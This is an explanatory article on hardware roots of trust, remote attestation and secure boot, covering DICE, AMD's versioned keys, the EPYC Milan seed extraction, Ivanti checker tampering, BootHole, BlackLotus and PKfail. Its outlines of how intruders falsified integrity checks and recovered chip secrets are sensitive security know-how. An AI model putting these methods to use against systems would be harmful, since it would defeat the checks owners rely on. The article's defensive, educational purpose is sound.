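# Hardware Roots of Trust and Independent Verification of Computer and AI Systems

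## Why a computer cannot vouch for itself

A hardware root of trust is a component, usually a small chip or a protected part of a processor, on which the rest of a computer's security depends. Engineers have to assume it behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it in the machine can check it. They build on roots of trust so that one party can find out what software is running on a computer that someone else controls, a procedure called remote attestation. A bank may want to do this before exchanging payments with a remote machine, and a company may want to do it before sending its secret AI model to a customer's device.

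### A compromised system controls its own answer

Suppose an intruder has taken over a computer's operating system, the software that runs all other programs and controls their access to the hardware. The owner might check for intruders by listing the running programs or starting a virus scanner. But ordinary programs like these rely on the operating system to read the disk and memory for them, so the intruder can remove anything that would reveal the intrusion. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that, without hardware support, a remote observer would receive the same report from a machine running a corrupted operating system as from a sound one.

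Bayes' rule makes the problem exact. Let C mean that the machine is compromised, S that it is sound, and r that it returns the reply "sound". The odds of compromise after the reply are

P(C | r) / P(S | r) = [P(r | C) / P(r | S)] × [P(C) / P(S)].

A sound machine returns r, and so does a compromised machine whose intruder controls the reply. The fraction in the first bracket is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. An owner who put the chance of an intrusion at one in twenty before asking should still put it at one in twenty. The reply carries information only to the extent that some intruders fail to control it. People can believe a computer only if it runs trustworthy code, and Matthew Garrett asks in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?* how they can tell whether it does.

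### Why a second check inside the system does not help

One remedy is to add another check that reads the machine at a lower level. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes such a tool, built at Microsoft Research. GhostBuster listed a computer's files twice, once through the ordinary Windows functions and once by reading the disk's master index directly, and then compared the lists. The researchers tested it on ten Windows programs that hid files, including rootkits (software that conceals an intruder's presence) and a keystroke logger, and it exposed hidden files from all ten.

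That success depended on the hiding program sitting above the lower scan. As Wang and colleagues acknowledged, a program with enough privilege can interfere with the lower scan as well. One rootkit in their study, called FU, showed how. It removed a running program from the operating system's own internal list of active programs, which was the list that GhostBuster's lower scan of running programs read. Two scans could then agree with each other and both be wrong. The more fundamental version of GhostBuster restarted the computer from a clean CD and read the suspect disk as plain data, at a cost of one and a half to three extra minutes. The hidden software was not running at that point and could not interfere. (The firmware that started the CD still had to be sound, a difficulty that comes back below.)

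Thomas and colleagues met the same limit two decades later with a more elaborate tool. It inspects the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while the kernel runs, and looks for the changes an intruder would need to make to remain in the system. The current version gets its data from that same kernel, so a rootkit written with the tool in mind could supply false data. The kernel in turn checks the tool's program file before starting it, so each depends on the other. A formal search for sequences of corruption and repair that would escape detection found none only after the researchers assumed that no attacker would exploit this mutual dependence. Older versions of the tool ran in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) with read-only access to the kernel's memory, where even a sophisticated rootkit could not falsify the data. Whether the inspected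 system can interfere with the tool matters much more than the number of inspections.

Intruders have exploited this weakness. Many organisations use Ivanti Connect Secure devices to let staff into their networks from outside. A built-in integrity checker compares each device's files with a list of expected values. According to TechTarget, Ivanti released an external version of the checker in January 2024 after attackers manipulated the internal one. In February, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies warned in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* that both versions had missed intrusions. CISA's investigators had found web pages that let attackers control devices remotely, even though the checker had reported no mismatched files on those devices. In some cases the intruders had removed their traces to make the device appear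 clean. Ivanti pointed to an improved external checker, which it had released two days before the advisory, and said it knew of no intruder who had kept access after a customer installed its security updates.

In the next campaign, the intruders went further. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025), in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation*, describe devices that displayed a convincing thirteen-step upgrade while blocking the real one, then reported the new version number. The intruders also rewrote the checker's list of expected values to match the files they had altered, and one of their programs signed the rewritten list with its own key. Ivanti and its customers still noticed the campaign partly through the checker's warnings, so an imperfect self-check can catch a careless intruder, but it offers little assurance against a careful one. CISA (2025) later described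 RESURGE, another malicious program for the same devices that manipulates integrity checks. By March 2026, the agency thought that copies might still be dormant and undetected, as Snow (2026) reports.

CISA concluded in a 2024 advisory that if a device's software can modify the tools that validate it, the only way to establish a root of trust is to send the device back to the manufacturer.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

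The Ivanti checker used the same cryptography as designs that resist this kind of attack, but its designers put the components in different places.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives an entirely different one. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to construct a file that produces a hash chosen in advance. Cryptographers call this property preimage resistance. A hash can therefore identify an entire operating system. When a system hashes a piece of software before using it, the resulting hash is called a measurement.

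A digital signature is meant to show who approved a piece of data. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but not who that holder is. The Ivanti intruders' signature was mathematically valid, but it matched a public key that they had placed on the device themselves.

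Certificates deal with this gap. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing*, writes one as sign_CA(isKey(TPM, pk)), which means that a certificate authority, an organisation that issues such statements, has signed the claim that the public key pk belongs to a particular security chip. To check that signature, a person needs the authority's own public key, which a second authority may certify, and so on up a certificate chain. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that the checking party accepted beforehand and keeps in its own storage. No further signature supports the anchor, so trust in it rests on somebody's decision to accept it.

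Designers keep the private key that signs statements about a machine in hardware, out of the operating system's reach. Fredrikson considers giving the key to the operating system and rejects the idea, because everyone who read the statements would have to assume that the operating system was uncompromised and had never leaked the key. Operating systems are large, faulty pieces of software that intruders routinely compromise.

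### From power-on to running software

A key in hardware does not by itself reveal what software the machine has loaded. The security chip in most computers, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), cannot inspect the rest of the machine. It stores what other components send it. In his slides, Garrett first proposes that the operating system supply the information, but this brings back the original problem. The solution is to collect the information before the operating system runs.

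A computer starts in stages. The first code to run is firmware, software that the manufacturer stores in the machine's chips instead of on its disk. An initial block of firmware starts the rest, which prepares the hardware and loads a small program called a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts services and applications. The running stage controls the machine, so a corrupted stage can load any code next and record a false measurement of it. An uncorrupted stage can measure the next one before handing over control. In the Linux system that Thomas and colleagues built, the firmware measures a small loader signed by Microsoft, this loader measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. A later script measures the security rules that the kernel will enforce.

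Nothing beneath the first component to run on a computer can measure it. Thomas and colleagues say of the firmware that this is "where we run out of turtles", an allusion to the story in which the world rests on a turtle that rests on another turtle. They make the substantial assumption that the attacker cannot modify the firmware, either in the field or in the supply chain. In a 1983 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a doctored compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, could plant a secret entrance in a login program and leave no trace in any source code. He warned that such faults are harder to detect at lower levels of the system, and that one in a processor's internal code would be almost impossible to find. Making the root small and hard to alter reduces the risk, but its integrity is still assumed rather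 than verified.

Every design that solves the self-report problem therefore needs four parts: a root, a chain of measurements from the root to the running software, a reference value, and a verifier. The reference value is the measurement the software ought to have, and it must come from a source other than the machine under examination. The verifier compares the actual measurement with the reference value, and it must be out of the machine's reach. The Ivanti device's internal checker had measurements and reference values, but the reference values and the comparison were both on the device, where the intruder could edit them.

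### The parties to an attestation

The common vocabulary for these arrangements comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops the internet's technical standards. Its authors, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work into roles. One of their examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine in an unknown state. A hospital might fill the main roles like this:

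| Role | Task | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The computer that requests the records |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware and keys are genuine | The maker of that computer's security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The publisher of its operating system |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against the endorsements, reference values and a policy | A checking service that the hospital runs |
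| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The server that holds the records |

One organisation can fill several roles. A manufacturer often supplies both endorsements and reference values, and a relying party may do its own verification. The attester's role needs the most care, because the part of the machine that takes measurements must be isolated from the part it measures. Birkholz and colleagues also note that "root of trust" usually refers to a component that somebody has to endorse because no evidence about it exists.

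Trust and trustworthiness are different, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Trust is a choice one party makes about another system, and it may be informed by that system's trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system itself. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the party must still choose whether to trust the system. A company may reject a trustworthy laptop because the company does not own it. A verifier accepts a chip maker's endorsements because the verifier's owner has chosen to trust that maker, and that trust may be misplaced.

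Some processors provide the isolation an attester needs through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to what was loaded. Intel's early version, SGX, protected a portion of a single application. Newer ones, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, so the software managing the physical computer cannot read the virtual machine's memory. However, Thomas and colleagues observe that Linux inside a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

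### Was the approval deserved?

Comparing measurements can show whether a system is the one we approved, but not whether it deserved approval. Fredrikson gives the example of a bootloader from a reputable source that contains an undiscovered flaw. Its measurement matches the reference value because a hash depends only on the code's bytes, not on how the code behaves. An attacker who exploits the flaw can take over a machine that has passed every check.

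The people and programs that give approval can also be at fault. *TrustMee* (2026), which presents a design for verifying evidence from many kinds of hardware, lists two failures that the design cannot detect: a logic error in a verification program that its owners have properly authorised, and a false endorsement from a trusted supplier that has been compromised. According to the paper, both affect attestation systems generally. AI systems have the same gap between being approved and working well. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a secret machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation. The manufacturer learns from this that the device runs approved software and will protect the model, but it has to find out in another way whether the model gives good answers.

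## Hardware roots of trust

A chain of measurements must begin with code that an intruder cannot rewrite, and the report at its end must be signed with a key hidden from intruders. Manufacturers provide both by permanently setting some of a chip's contents when they make it.

### What the factory fixes

A processor reads its first instructions after power-on from its boot ROM (read-only memory). The manufacturer builds these instructions into the chip's circuitry, so no program can change them later. In its guidance for device makers, Google counts such code as hardware, a term it uses for anything designed to be unchangeable after manufacturing.

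Every chip of a given design carries the same ROM, which makes ROM a poor place for secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an encryption key in the boot ROM of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that is identical on every Milan machine, so anyone who extracts it from one chip has it for all of them.

Secrets that differ from chip to chip go into fuses, tiny elements that each store one bit. A pulse of high voltage blows a fuse, permanently changing it from 0 to 1. On Milan, 32 bytes of fuses hold the secret from which the chip derives its keys for signing attestation reports. Fuses can also hold the hash of a public key, so that the chip can recognise firmware from the key's owner. Storing the hash instead of the key saves space, since an RSA public key often takes 256 or 512 bytes and its SHA-384 hash takes 48. The key can stay in ordinary rewritable storage,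 because the chip hashes it at each start and rejects it if the result doesn't match the hash in the fuses.

Fuses are less permanent than ROM. Computer makers blow some of them after the processor leaves the factory, for instance to record whose firmware it should accept. An unblown fuse can still be blown later unless the chip blocks further writing, which mattered on Milan.

Boot ROM is permanent, so a manufacturer cannot correct a flaw in the boot ROM of chips it has already sold. Designers therefore have good reason to keep that code short and leave most of the work to firmware that they can update.

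### Measurement, storage and reporting

The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body that writes the TPM standard. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) requires three roots of trust:

- The root of trust for measurement takes the first measurement. It is normally the main processor running its first instructions after a reset.
- The root of trust for storage keeps the measurements where other software cannot overwrite them.
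- The root of trust for reporting signs statements about what the storage root holds.

TianoCore's *Looking Forward*, a guide from an open-source firmware project, also explains that a TPM stores and reports measurements but does not make them, so if the first hash is false, the TPM still reports it with a valid signature.

The division also means that a verifier may know that a genuine TPM signed a report without knowing which machine's measurements that TPM received. The standard addresses this with a platform certificate, in which the computer's maker vouches that the TPM is physically bound to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group relies on expert evaluation and on certificates describing how a root was built for confidence in the roots themselves.

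### Start-up code that measured itself

For years, the measurement root in many computers was ordinary rewritable software. *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes this arrangement, in which the first block of firmware, called the initial boot block, measures itself, then measures the next block and hands control to it.

An intruder who can rewrite the storage chip that holds this firmware can replace the initial boot block. The replacement can report the original's hash as its own and falsify all later measurements. This is the same problem as a compromised operating system, one level lower, and a TPM does not solve it.

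Processor makers responded by moving a check outside the block. Intel's version is Boot Guard, and AMD's is Hardware Validated Boot, also known as Platform Secure Boot. In both, the processor validates code supplied by its maker, and that code validates the initial boot block. If an intruder rewrites the block, the block fails a signature check (explained in the next section) that starts from something the intruder cannot rewrite.

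However, this gives the machine a hardware root for verification, not for measurement. The check establishes that an approved party signed the block, but it doesn't give an outside verifier an independent record of which block ran, and an old, flawed block may still carry a valid signature. Intel's original design for Boot Guard included a measurement mode, in which Intel's own module would have taken the first measurement. According to coreboot, this mode was never deployed.

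Many machines lack even the signature check. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard manufacturers leave AMD's version unconfigured. Turning it on ties the processor permanently to one manufacturer's firmware, so the owner can't move the processor to another company's board.

Some processors also offer a dynamic root of trust for measurement, in which a special instruction makes the processor start a new chain of measurements while the computer is running. The processor replaces the rewritable start-up code as the measurement root for this chain. The TPM reserves separate registers for the chain and restricts what can write to them, so software cannot simply imitate this process.

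### Where designers put the root

A separate TPM chip has its own processor and memory, and the rest of the computer can reach it only by exchanging messages over a slow connection. It has a clear boundary and a narrow job. The standard also allows a TPM to be a program on the main processor, running in a special mode with memory that other software cannot reach. This avoids the need for a separate chip, but the TPM then depends on the main processor to enforce the separation.

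AMD's server processors contain a security processor on the same piece of silicon as the main cores. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it as a small ARM processor with its own firmware that starts before the main cores do. For a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment, it measures the initial memory, keeps the result and signs the report. One component fills all three roles, and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) cannot read its internal state. But this component also generates encryption keys, initialises the hardware and controls the life cycle of every protected virtual machine, so a flaw in any of this code may expose the signing secret. Outsiders have trouble looking for such flaws. AMD published part of the firmware in 2023, but Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how the chip protects its root secret.

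Two newer projects publish their designs. One is OpenTitan, a security chip that Google and its partners developed over seven years. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the Nuvoton-made chip were on sale. lowRISC, which looks after the project, expected the chip to reach Google's data centres later in the year. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes the German research institute's analysis of engineering samples and production chips under a strong attack model. The analysis led to several hardening measures for later versions.

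Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers build into a larger processor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a root of trust for measurement inside data-centre chips, including graphics processors. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. The full version uses 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys, according to the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The project publishes its design and test results, and outside firms review the design. Microsoft hired one of them, the security company NCC Group, to examine an early version (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023).

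Open designs let outsiders find mistakes before attackers do, but buyers still have to trust the factory to build the published circuit and handle each chip's secrets properly. Caliptra also depends partly on other components of the chip that contains it. In the start-up sequence that CHIPS Alliance (2025) presents, a separate root of trust in the larger chip sends measurements to Caliptra.

### DICE: a secret for every layer

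Small devices often have no room for a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes an alternative, DICE, that needs little more than a secret in the hardware and a way to lock it. DICE mixes each measurement into a secret, so that different software gets different keys, rather than storing measurements in a separate chip.

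The calculation uses an HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Without the key, nobody can compute the result. Let UDS be the unique device secret in the fuses, H a hash function, and L₁ the first software to run after the boot ROM. A typical device then starts as follows:

1. After a reset, the boot ROM reads the UDS from the fuses.
2. It computes H(L₁), the measurement of the first software.
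3. It computes a new secret, called a compound device identifier: CDI₁ = HMAC(UDS, H(L₁)).
4. It locks the UDS against any reading until the next reset and erases every copy from memory.
5. It starts L₁ and hands over CDI₁.

L₁ then uses CDI₁ as its starting secret. Before it runs the next layer, L₂, it computes CDI₂ = HMAC(CDI₁, H(L₂)), and each layer does the same for the next, up to the operating system. Phones and other devices that follow Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* also mix in settings, such as whether secure boot is on.

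Suppose an intruder replaces L₁ with a malicious program, M. The boot ROM then computes HMAC(UDS, H(M)), which differs from the original CDI₁, and every later secret changes too. M cannot compute the original CDI₁ because that requires the UDS, which is already locked.

Each layer derives a pair of signing keys from its secret so that an outsider can detect the change. Before starting the next layer, it signs a certificate containing the next layer's measurement and public key. A verifier checks these certificates in order, starting from the device's permanent key. M cannot avoid detection by signing a false certificate for itself, because the boot ROM has already signed one containing M's true hash.

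The scheme also allows recovery after an attack. Suppose the approved version of L₁ has a flaw that lets an attacker steal CDI₁ and impersonate a sound device. The manufacturer can release a corrected L₁ with a different hash, which receives a new secret that the attacker cannot derive from the old one. Verifiers can then stop accepting the flawed version and accept the corrected one. However, every legitimate update to L₁ also changes the device's identity, so the manufacturer has to plan for that.

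All of this assumes that the boot ROM works correctly and that later software never obtains the UDS. Nothing measures the DICE code itself. The specification lets manufacturers make that code updatable on complex chips, but an update would not normally change the CDI, so customers must trust the update process without evidence from the device.

### AMD's versioned keys

AMD faced a related problem with old firmware. In the first versions of its SEV technology, each chip signed attestation reports with one permanent key. An attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key, and forge reports showing any firmware version. Updating the firmware did not help because the key stayed the same.

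SEV-SNP replaced this with the versioned chip endorsement key, or VCEK. Each firmware component has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. Let T₂₅₅ be the root seed in the fuses. The boot ROM produces a value for each lower version by hashing the one above it:

Tᵢ₋₁ = H(Tᵢ).

The value for version 21 is therefore 255 − 21 = 234 hashes away from the root seed, and the value for version 20 is 235 hashes away. Firmware at version 21 can hash its value once and get the value for version 20:

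T₂₀ = H(T₂₁).

To get a later version's value, firmware at version 20 would have to find an input that hashes to T₂₀, which preimage resistance makes infeasible. The boot ROM erases the values above the current version and locks the root seed before any updatable firmware runs. An attacker who takes over version 20 can then forge reports for version 20 and below, but a verifier that requires version 21 will reject them.

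(The real calculation repeats this chain for three layers: the security processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. The final key depends on all three version numbers, and AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and versions.)

AMD deliberately lets new firmware compute older keys. Asad and colleagues explain that after an update, AMD's servers need some time to make the new certificates available. Until then, the machine can keep signing with the previous version's key.

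DICE ties a secret to the exact code, while AMD ties it to a version number assigned to the code, so AMD can publish several releases under one number without changing any keys. AMD's scheme is secure only if the number is assigned honestly and the root seed, T₂₅₅, stays secret, because anyone who holds the seed can calculate the secret for every version, including future ones.

### The EPYC Milan extraction

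In 2026 Shen and Qin used software alone to recover that seed from Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

Shen and Qin's attack had two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run the attackers' code on the security processor under outdated firmware. This alone achieved little against a careful verifier, because AMD's versioned keys worked as intended and the attackers could obtain only the secrets of the lowest version. The second stage, BadFuse, defeated that protection. The chip blocked reads of the secret fuses once the boot ROM had finished with them, but it did not block writes. The attackers found two independent ways to use this omission to recover the full root seed.

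The experiments used EPYC 7413 processors. The attacker needs full administrative control of the machine and the ability to rewrite its firmware storage, but does not have to open the case. A different team had extracted these seeds in 2021 by interfering with the chip's power supply, which requires physical access. AMD's security model excludes physical attacks, but not a hostile operator who controls all the ordinary software, and such an operator can do everything the new attack requires. The result applies only to Milan. Firmware for AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations has an extra check that stops the first stage of the attack.

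Each chip has its own seed, so extracting one doesn't reveal the others, but one may be enough to deceive a customer. An operator with a single extracted seed could sign a report for a virtual machine that has no protection, and the signature would trace back to a genuine AMD certificate. A customer who accepts any genuine Milan chip could not detect this before sending confidential data.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on firmware from that fix onwards. Shen and Qin reproduce a reply of 29 April in which AMD's internal expert saw no need to act on the second stage, because it depends on the first stage and its previously disclosed flaw.

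That answer is reasonable for an owner who wants to keep intruders out and runs current firmware. It is much weaker when the operator is the adversary. Shen and Qin point out that the flaw is in the boot ROM, which nobody can change, and that Milan cannot stop an operator from reinstalling the old bootloader. The 2021 fix relied on the versioned keys to make such a downgrade visible to verifiers, but they can no longer detect it once an operator has the root seed.

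Some owners are at risk even if they never use attestation, because a supplier could plant code in the firmware of a Milan server, or of a workstation with the related Threadripper PRO 59x5WX processor, and the machine would still start normally. For the workstations, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the firmware storage.

### Why an update cannot repair a leaked root

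Most flaws in attested systems, even serious ones, have a standard repair. In 2025 AMD disclosed that an attacker with administrator privileges could load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. AMD released new microcode, along with firmware that lets a virtual machine confirm from the attestation report that the fix is installed. The repair works because an attacker running the old version cannot produce the new version's signature.

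This reasoning fails if the root seed has leaked. Suppose AMD releases version 22. The chip computes its new value by hashing the root seed 233 times, and the attacker can compute the same value in the same way. The update might fix the vulnerability that leaked the seed, but the attacker still has the seed, and the update can't replace it because it is fixed in the chip's fuses.

In a comparable case, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced on 31 March 2026 the extraction of a root key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-power Intel processors for consumer devices. The key protects data that programs store using SGX, Intel's early trusted execution environment. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that no microcode update can change fuses, though nobody has demonstrated the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

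For the next generation of chips, Shen and Qin suggest blocking writes to the secret fuses, or following DICE and mixing the firmware's actual hash into the keys. With the second change, AMD could no longer sign with older versions' keys or publish several releases under one version number. Neither change would protect a seed that someone has already obtained.

The remaining remedy for existing chips is to stop trusting some of them. A verifier could reject every Milan processor, including the many whose seeds are still secret. To reject only the compromised ones, it would need another source to identify them, because a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a workaround proposed after an earlier attack, in which each cloud provider would keep a list of its own chips' keys and check customers' attestation requests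 against it. That would expose a report signed with the key of a chip the provider doesn't own. But the customer would then have to trust the cloud provider, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

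## Secure boot

Boot Guard and AMD's equivalent check a signature on a computer's first block of firmware. Secure boot extends this check to the later stages of start-up. Each stage verifies that the next has an approved signature before running it. How well this protects a machine depends on who may approve software and how quickly they can withdraw a mistaken approval.

### AEGIS

The secure boot design goes back to AEGIS, which *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1997) proposed for ordinary IBM-compatible PCs. Earlier proposals either required a special cryptographic processor that took control of the machine first or did not check the firmware. AEGIS needed only modified firmware and an inexpensive memory card.

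The researchers divided the start-up process into levels. Level 0 is a small block of firmware that contains the checking code, and the operating system's kernel sits at level 4. Let Iᵢ mean that level i is intact, and let Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁) mean that level i has hashed the next level and found that the hash matches a stored signature. Then

I₀ = True,

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a level counts as intact only if the level below it is intact and the check succeeded. On a real PC the formula is slightly more complicated, because the firmware runs code from each expansion card and then takes control back. For the first line, Arbaugh and colleagues assumed that nobody had replaced the motherboard, the processor or the first part of the firmware. Boot code fixed in the chip now makes that assumption easier to defend.

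They estimated that all the checks would add 0.17 seconds to the start-up time of a 90 MHz Pentium computer, most of it spent checking the kernel.

A computer that finds a bad signature but only issues a warning may go on to run malicious code. If it refuses to run the component, an attacker can disable the machine just by damaging a file. AEGIS instead fetched a good copy from the memory card or a trusted computer on the network, repaired the damage and restarted. The team had a prototype on Intel hardware by the following year. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998) describes it.

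AEGIS also stopped people from changing their own machines. A new expansion card or operating system would fail the check, because the firmware held no signature for it. The researchers were writing a program that would let a system administrator add and remove signatures. On most PCs today, Microsoft and the computer's manufacturer decide which signatures to add and remove.

### Who approves software on a PC

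Secure boot reached ordinary PCs in 2012 with Windows 8. It belongs to UEFI, the industry standard for PC firmware, and it relies on two keys or sets of keys and two lists, all kept in the firmware's rewritable storage. Microsoft (2025) describes who controls each:

| Item | Purpose | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | Authorises changes to the key-exchange keys | The computer's manufacturer |
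| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Authorise changes to the two lists below | Microsoft, often with the manufacturer |
| Allowed list (DB) | Names the signers whose software may run | Microsoft and the manufacturer |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Names software and signers that may no longer run | Microsoft |

When the computer starts, the firmware first checks option ROMs, the drivers stored on expansion cards such as graphics cards. It then checks the bootloader and hands control to it. The Windows bootloader checks the Windows kernel before loading it.

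The firmware applies the same rule to every program x that it is about to run:

run x only if [x matches DB] and not [x matches DBX].

A program matches a list if the list contains either the program's hash or a certificate that the program's signature traces back to. The revoked list takes priority, so Microsoft can block one faulty bootloader without withdrawing approval from everything else signed with the same key. If a program fails the test, the firmware doesn't run it and, depending on the machine, either tries another disk or stops with an error message. UEFI does not require the automatic repair that AEGIS offered.

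Linux was hard to fit into this scheme because it comes in many versions from many publishers, and manufacturers were unlikely to install a certificate for each. The solution was a small bootloader called shim. Each publisher builds its own certificate into a copy of shim and submits the copy to Microsoft for signing. The firmware accepts shim because of Microsoft's signature, and shim then checks the main Linux bootloader, usually GRUB, against the publisher's certificate. The publisher can therefore release a new GRUB or kernel without having Microsoft sign it. Owners can also add their own certificates to shim, but they must confirm the change at the machine during start-up, so an intruder working over the network cannot do it alone.

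### Approved software with a flaw

A program that passes the firmware's check was signed with an approved key and has not been revoked on that machine. It may still have flaws, and an intruder may have installed it in place of a newer version.

In July 2020, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a vulnerability called BootHole in the GRUB bootloader. GRUB reads its settings from a text file, which is unsigned because its contents differ between machines. Eclypsium found that GRUB handled oversized entries in this file incorrectly, so an intruder who already had administrator rights could use the file to run code inside the bootloader. Every signature would remain valid because the intruder would not have changed GRUB itself. The intruder would control the machine before the operating system and its defences started, and could keep that control even after the owner reinstalled the system.

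Most Windows machines were exposed too, even those that had never run Linux. Their allowed lists included the certificate Microsoft uses to sign shim, so an intruder could bring a signed shim and a flawed GRUB and boot the machine with them. A single flawed program can therefore compromise a PC if one of the PC's approved signers signed it and nobody has revoked it.

### Revocations that arrive late

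Fixing GRUB did not stop the flawed copies from passing the signature check, so Microsoft also had to add them to the revocation list. According to shim's developers, the BootHole revocations added three certificates and 150 hashes, which took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC sets aside for the list. A few more incidents on that scale would have filled it.

The developers responded with a numbering scheme called SBAT. Each component carries a generation number, and the machine stores the lowest number it will accept. Raising the minimum rules out all older copies at once, much as a verifier can reject old AMD firmware by its version number.

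Revocation also carries a risk that ordinary updates do not, because a machine that still depends on the revoked program will not start. In August 2024 Microsoft distributed a new SBAT minimum through Windows Update. It meant to exclude computers that could start either Windows or Linux, but it failed to detect some of them, and Linux no longer started on those machines.

Fear of this outcome makes companies cautious about revoking old bootloaders, and BlackLotus showed that this caution can leave computers vulnerable. BlackLotus is a bootkit, a malicious program that takes control during start-up. Criminals were advertising it for $5,000 by October 2022, and the security company ESET published an analysis in March 2023. BlackLotus exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader that Microsoft had corrected in January 2022. Fully updated Windows 11 machines were still vulnerable because Microsoft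 had not revoked the old bootloaders (Windows Latest, 2026). BlackLotus installed one of these, and could then switch off disk encryption and Microsoft's antivirus program.

Microsoft delayed revoking the old bootloaders because they were also on installation discs, recovery drives and backups around the world, which would have stopped working on an updated machine. When it released revocations for a related flaw in May 2023, it left them off by default and asked administrators to update their recovery media first. It planned eventually to revoke the 2011 certificate used to verify all the old Windows bootloaders. After that revocation, a machine can start Windows only if it already trusts the replacement certificate. Debian (2026), the volunteer project that produces one of the main versions of Linux, strongly advises against revoking whole certificates because of the possible side effects.

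### A test key in finished products

Both of those failures involved software that a legitimate signer had approved. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported a failure, which it named PKfail, at the top of the hierarchy.

American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, gave computer makers sample firmware containing a test platform key. The certificate's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and each manufacturer was supposed to replace the key with its own, but many never did. Binarly counted almost 900 models with such test keys, in firmware dating from 2012 to 2024. The private half of one key had appeared in a public code repository, protected only by a four-character password.

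Anyone with that private key and administrator rights on an affected machine could approve their own key-exchange key, use it to add entries to the allowed list, and then run any start-up software. They could also delete revocations. The machine would still show that secure boot was on, and every check would pass.

A leaked platform key can be replaced because it is in rewritable storage, unlike a secret in a chip's fuses. But the owner needs new firmware from the manufacturer, and a manufacturer that shipped a test key for years may be slow to supply it.

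### The 2011 certificates expire

Microsoft issued the certificates for the first secure boot PCs in 2011, with a life of fifteen years. They ran out in stages during 2026:

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What Microsoft signed with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| UEFI CA | 27 June | Shim, other outside bootloaders and option ROMs | UEFI CA 2023 and Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
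| Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows bootloader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

The UEFI CA has two successors so that a machine can accept a graphics card's driver without also accepting every third-party bootloader. Fewer Windows machines would have been exposed to BootHole if the CA had been split earlier.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) confirms that a machine without the new certificates will still start and operate normally, despite some owners' fears. Debian explains that firmware that follows the UEFI standard should ignore the dates on certificates, so software with an old signature continues to pass. The 2026 expiry only ended Microsoft's ability to sign anything new with the old keys. A flawed bootloader with a 2011 signature therefore still runs on any machine that trusts the 2011 certificate, unless somebody has revoked the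 bootloader.

A machine that has only the old key-exchange key can no longer receive new revocations, because it accepts changes to its lists only if they are signed with a key that Microsoft no longer uses. According to Microsoft's 2025 support page, it also stops receiving updates to the Windows bootloader and other protections for early start-up. Other Windows updates, including the monthly security fixes, still install. If new malware like BlackLotus appears, a machine without the new key will go on accepting the software it exploits, while an updated machine can block it.

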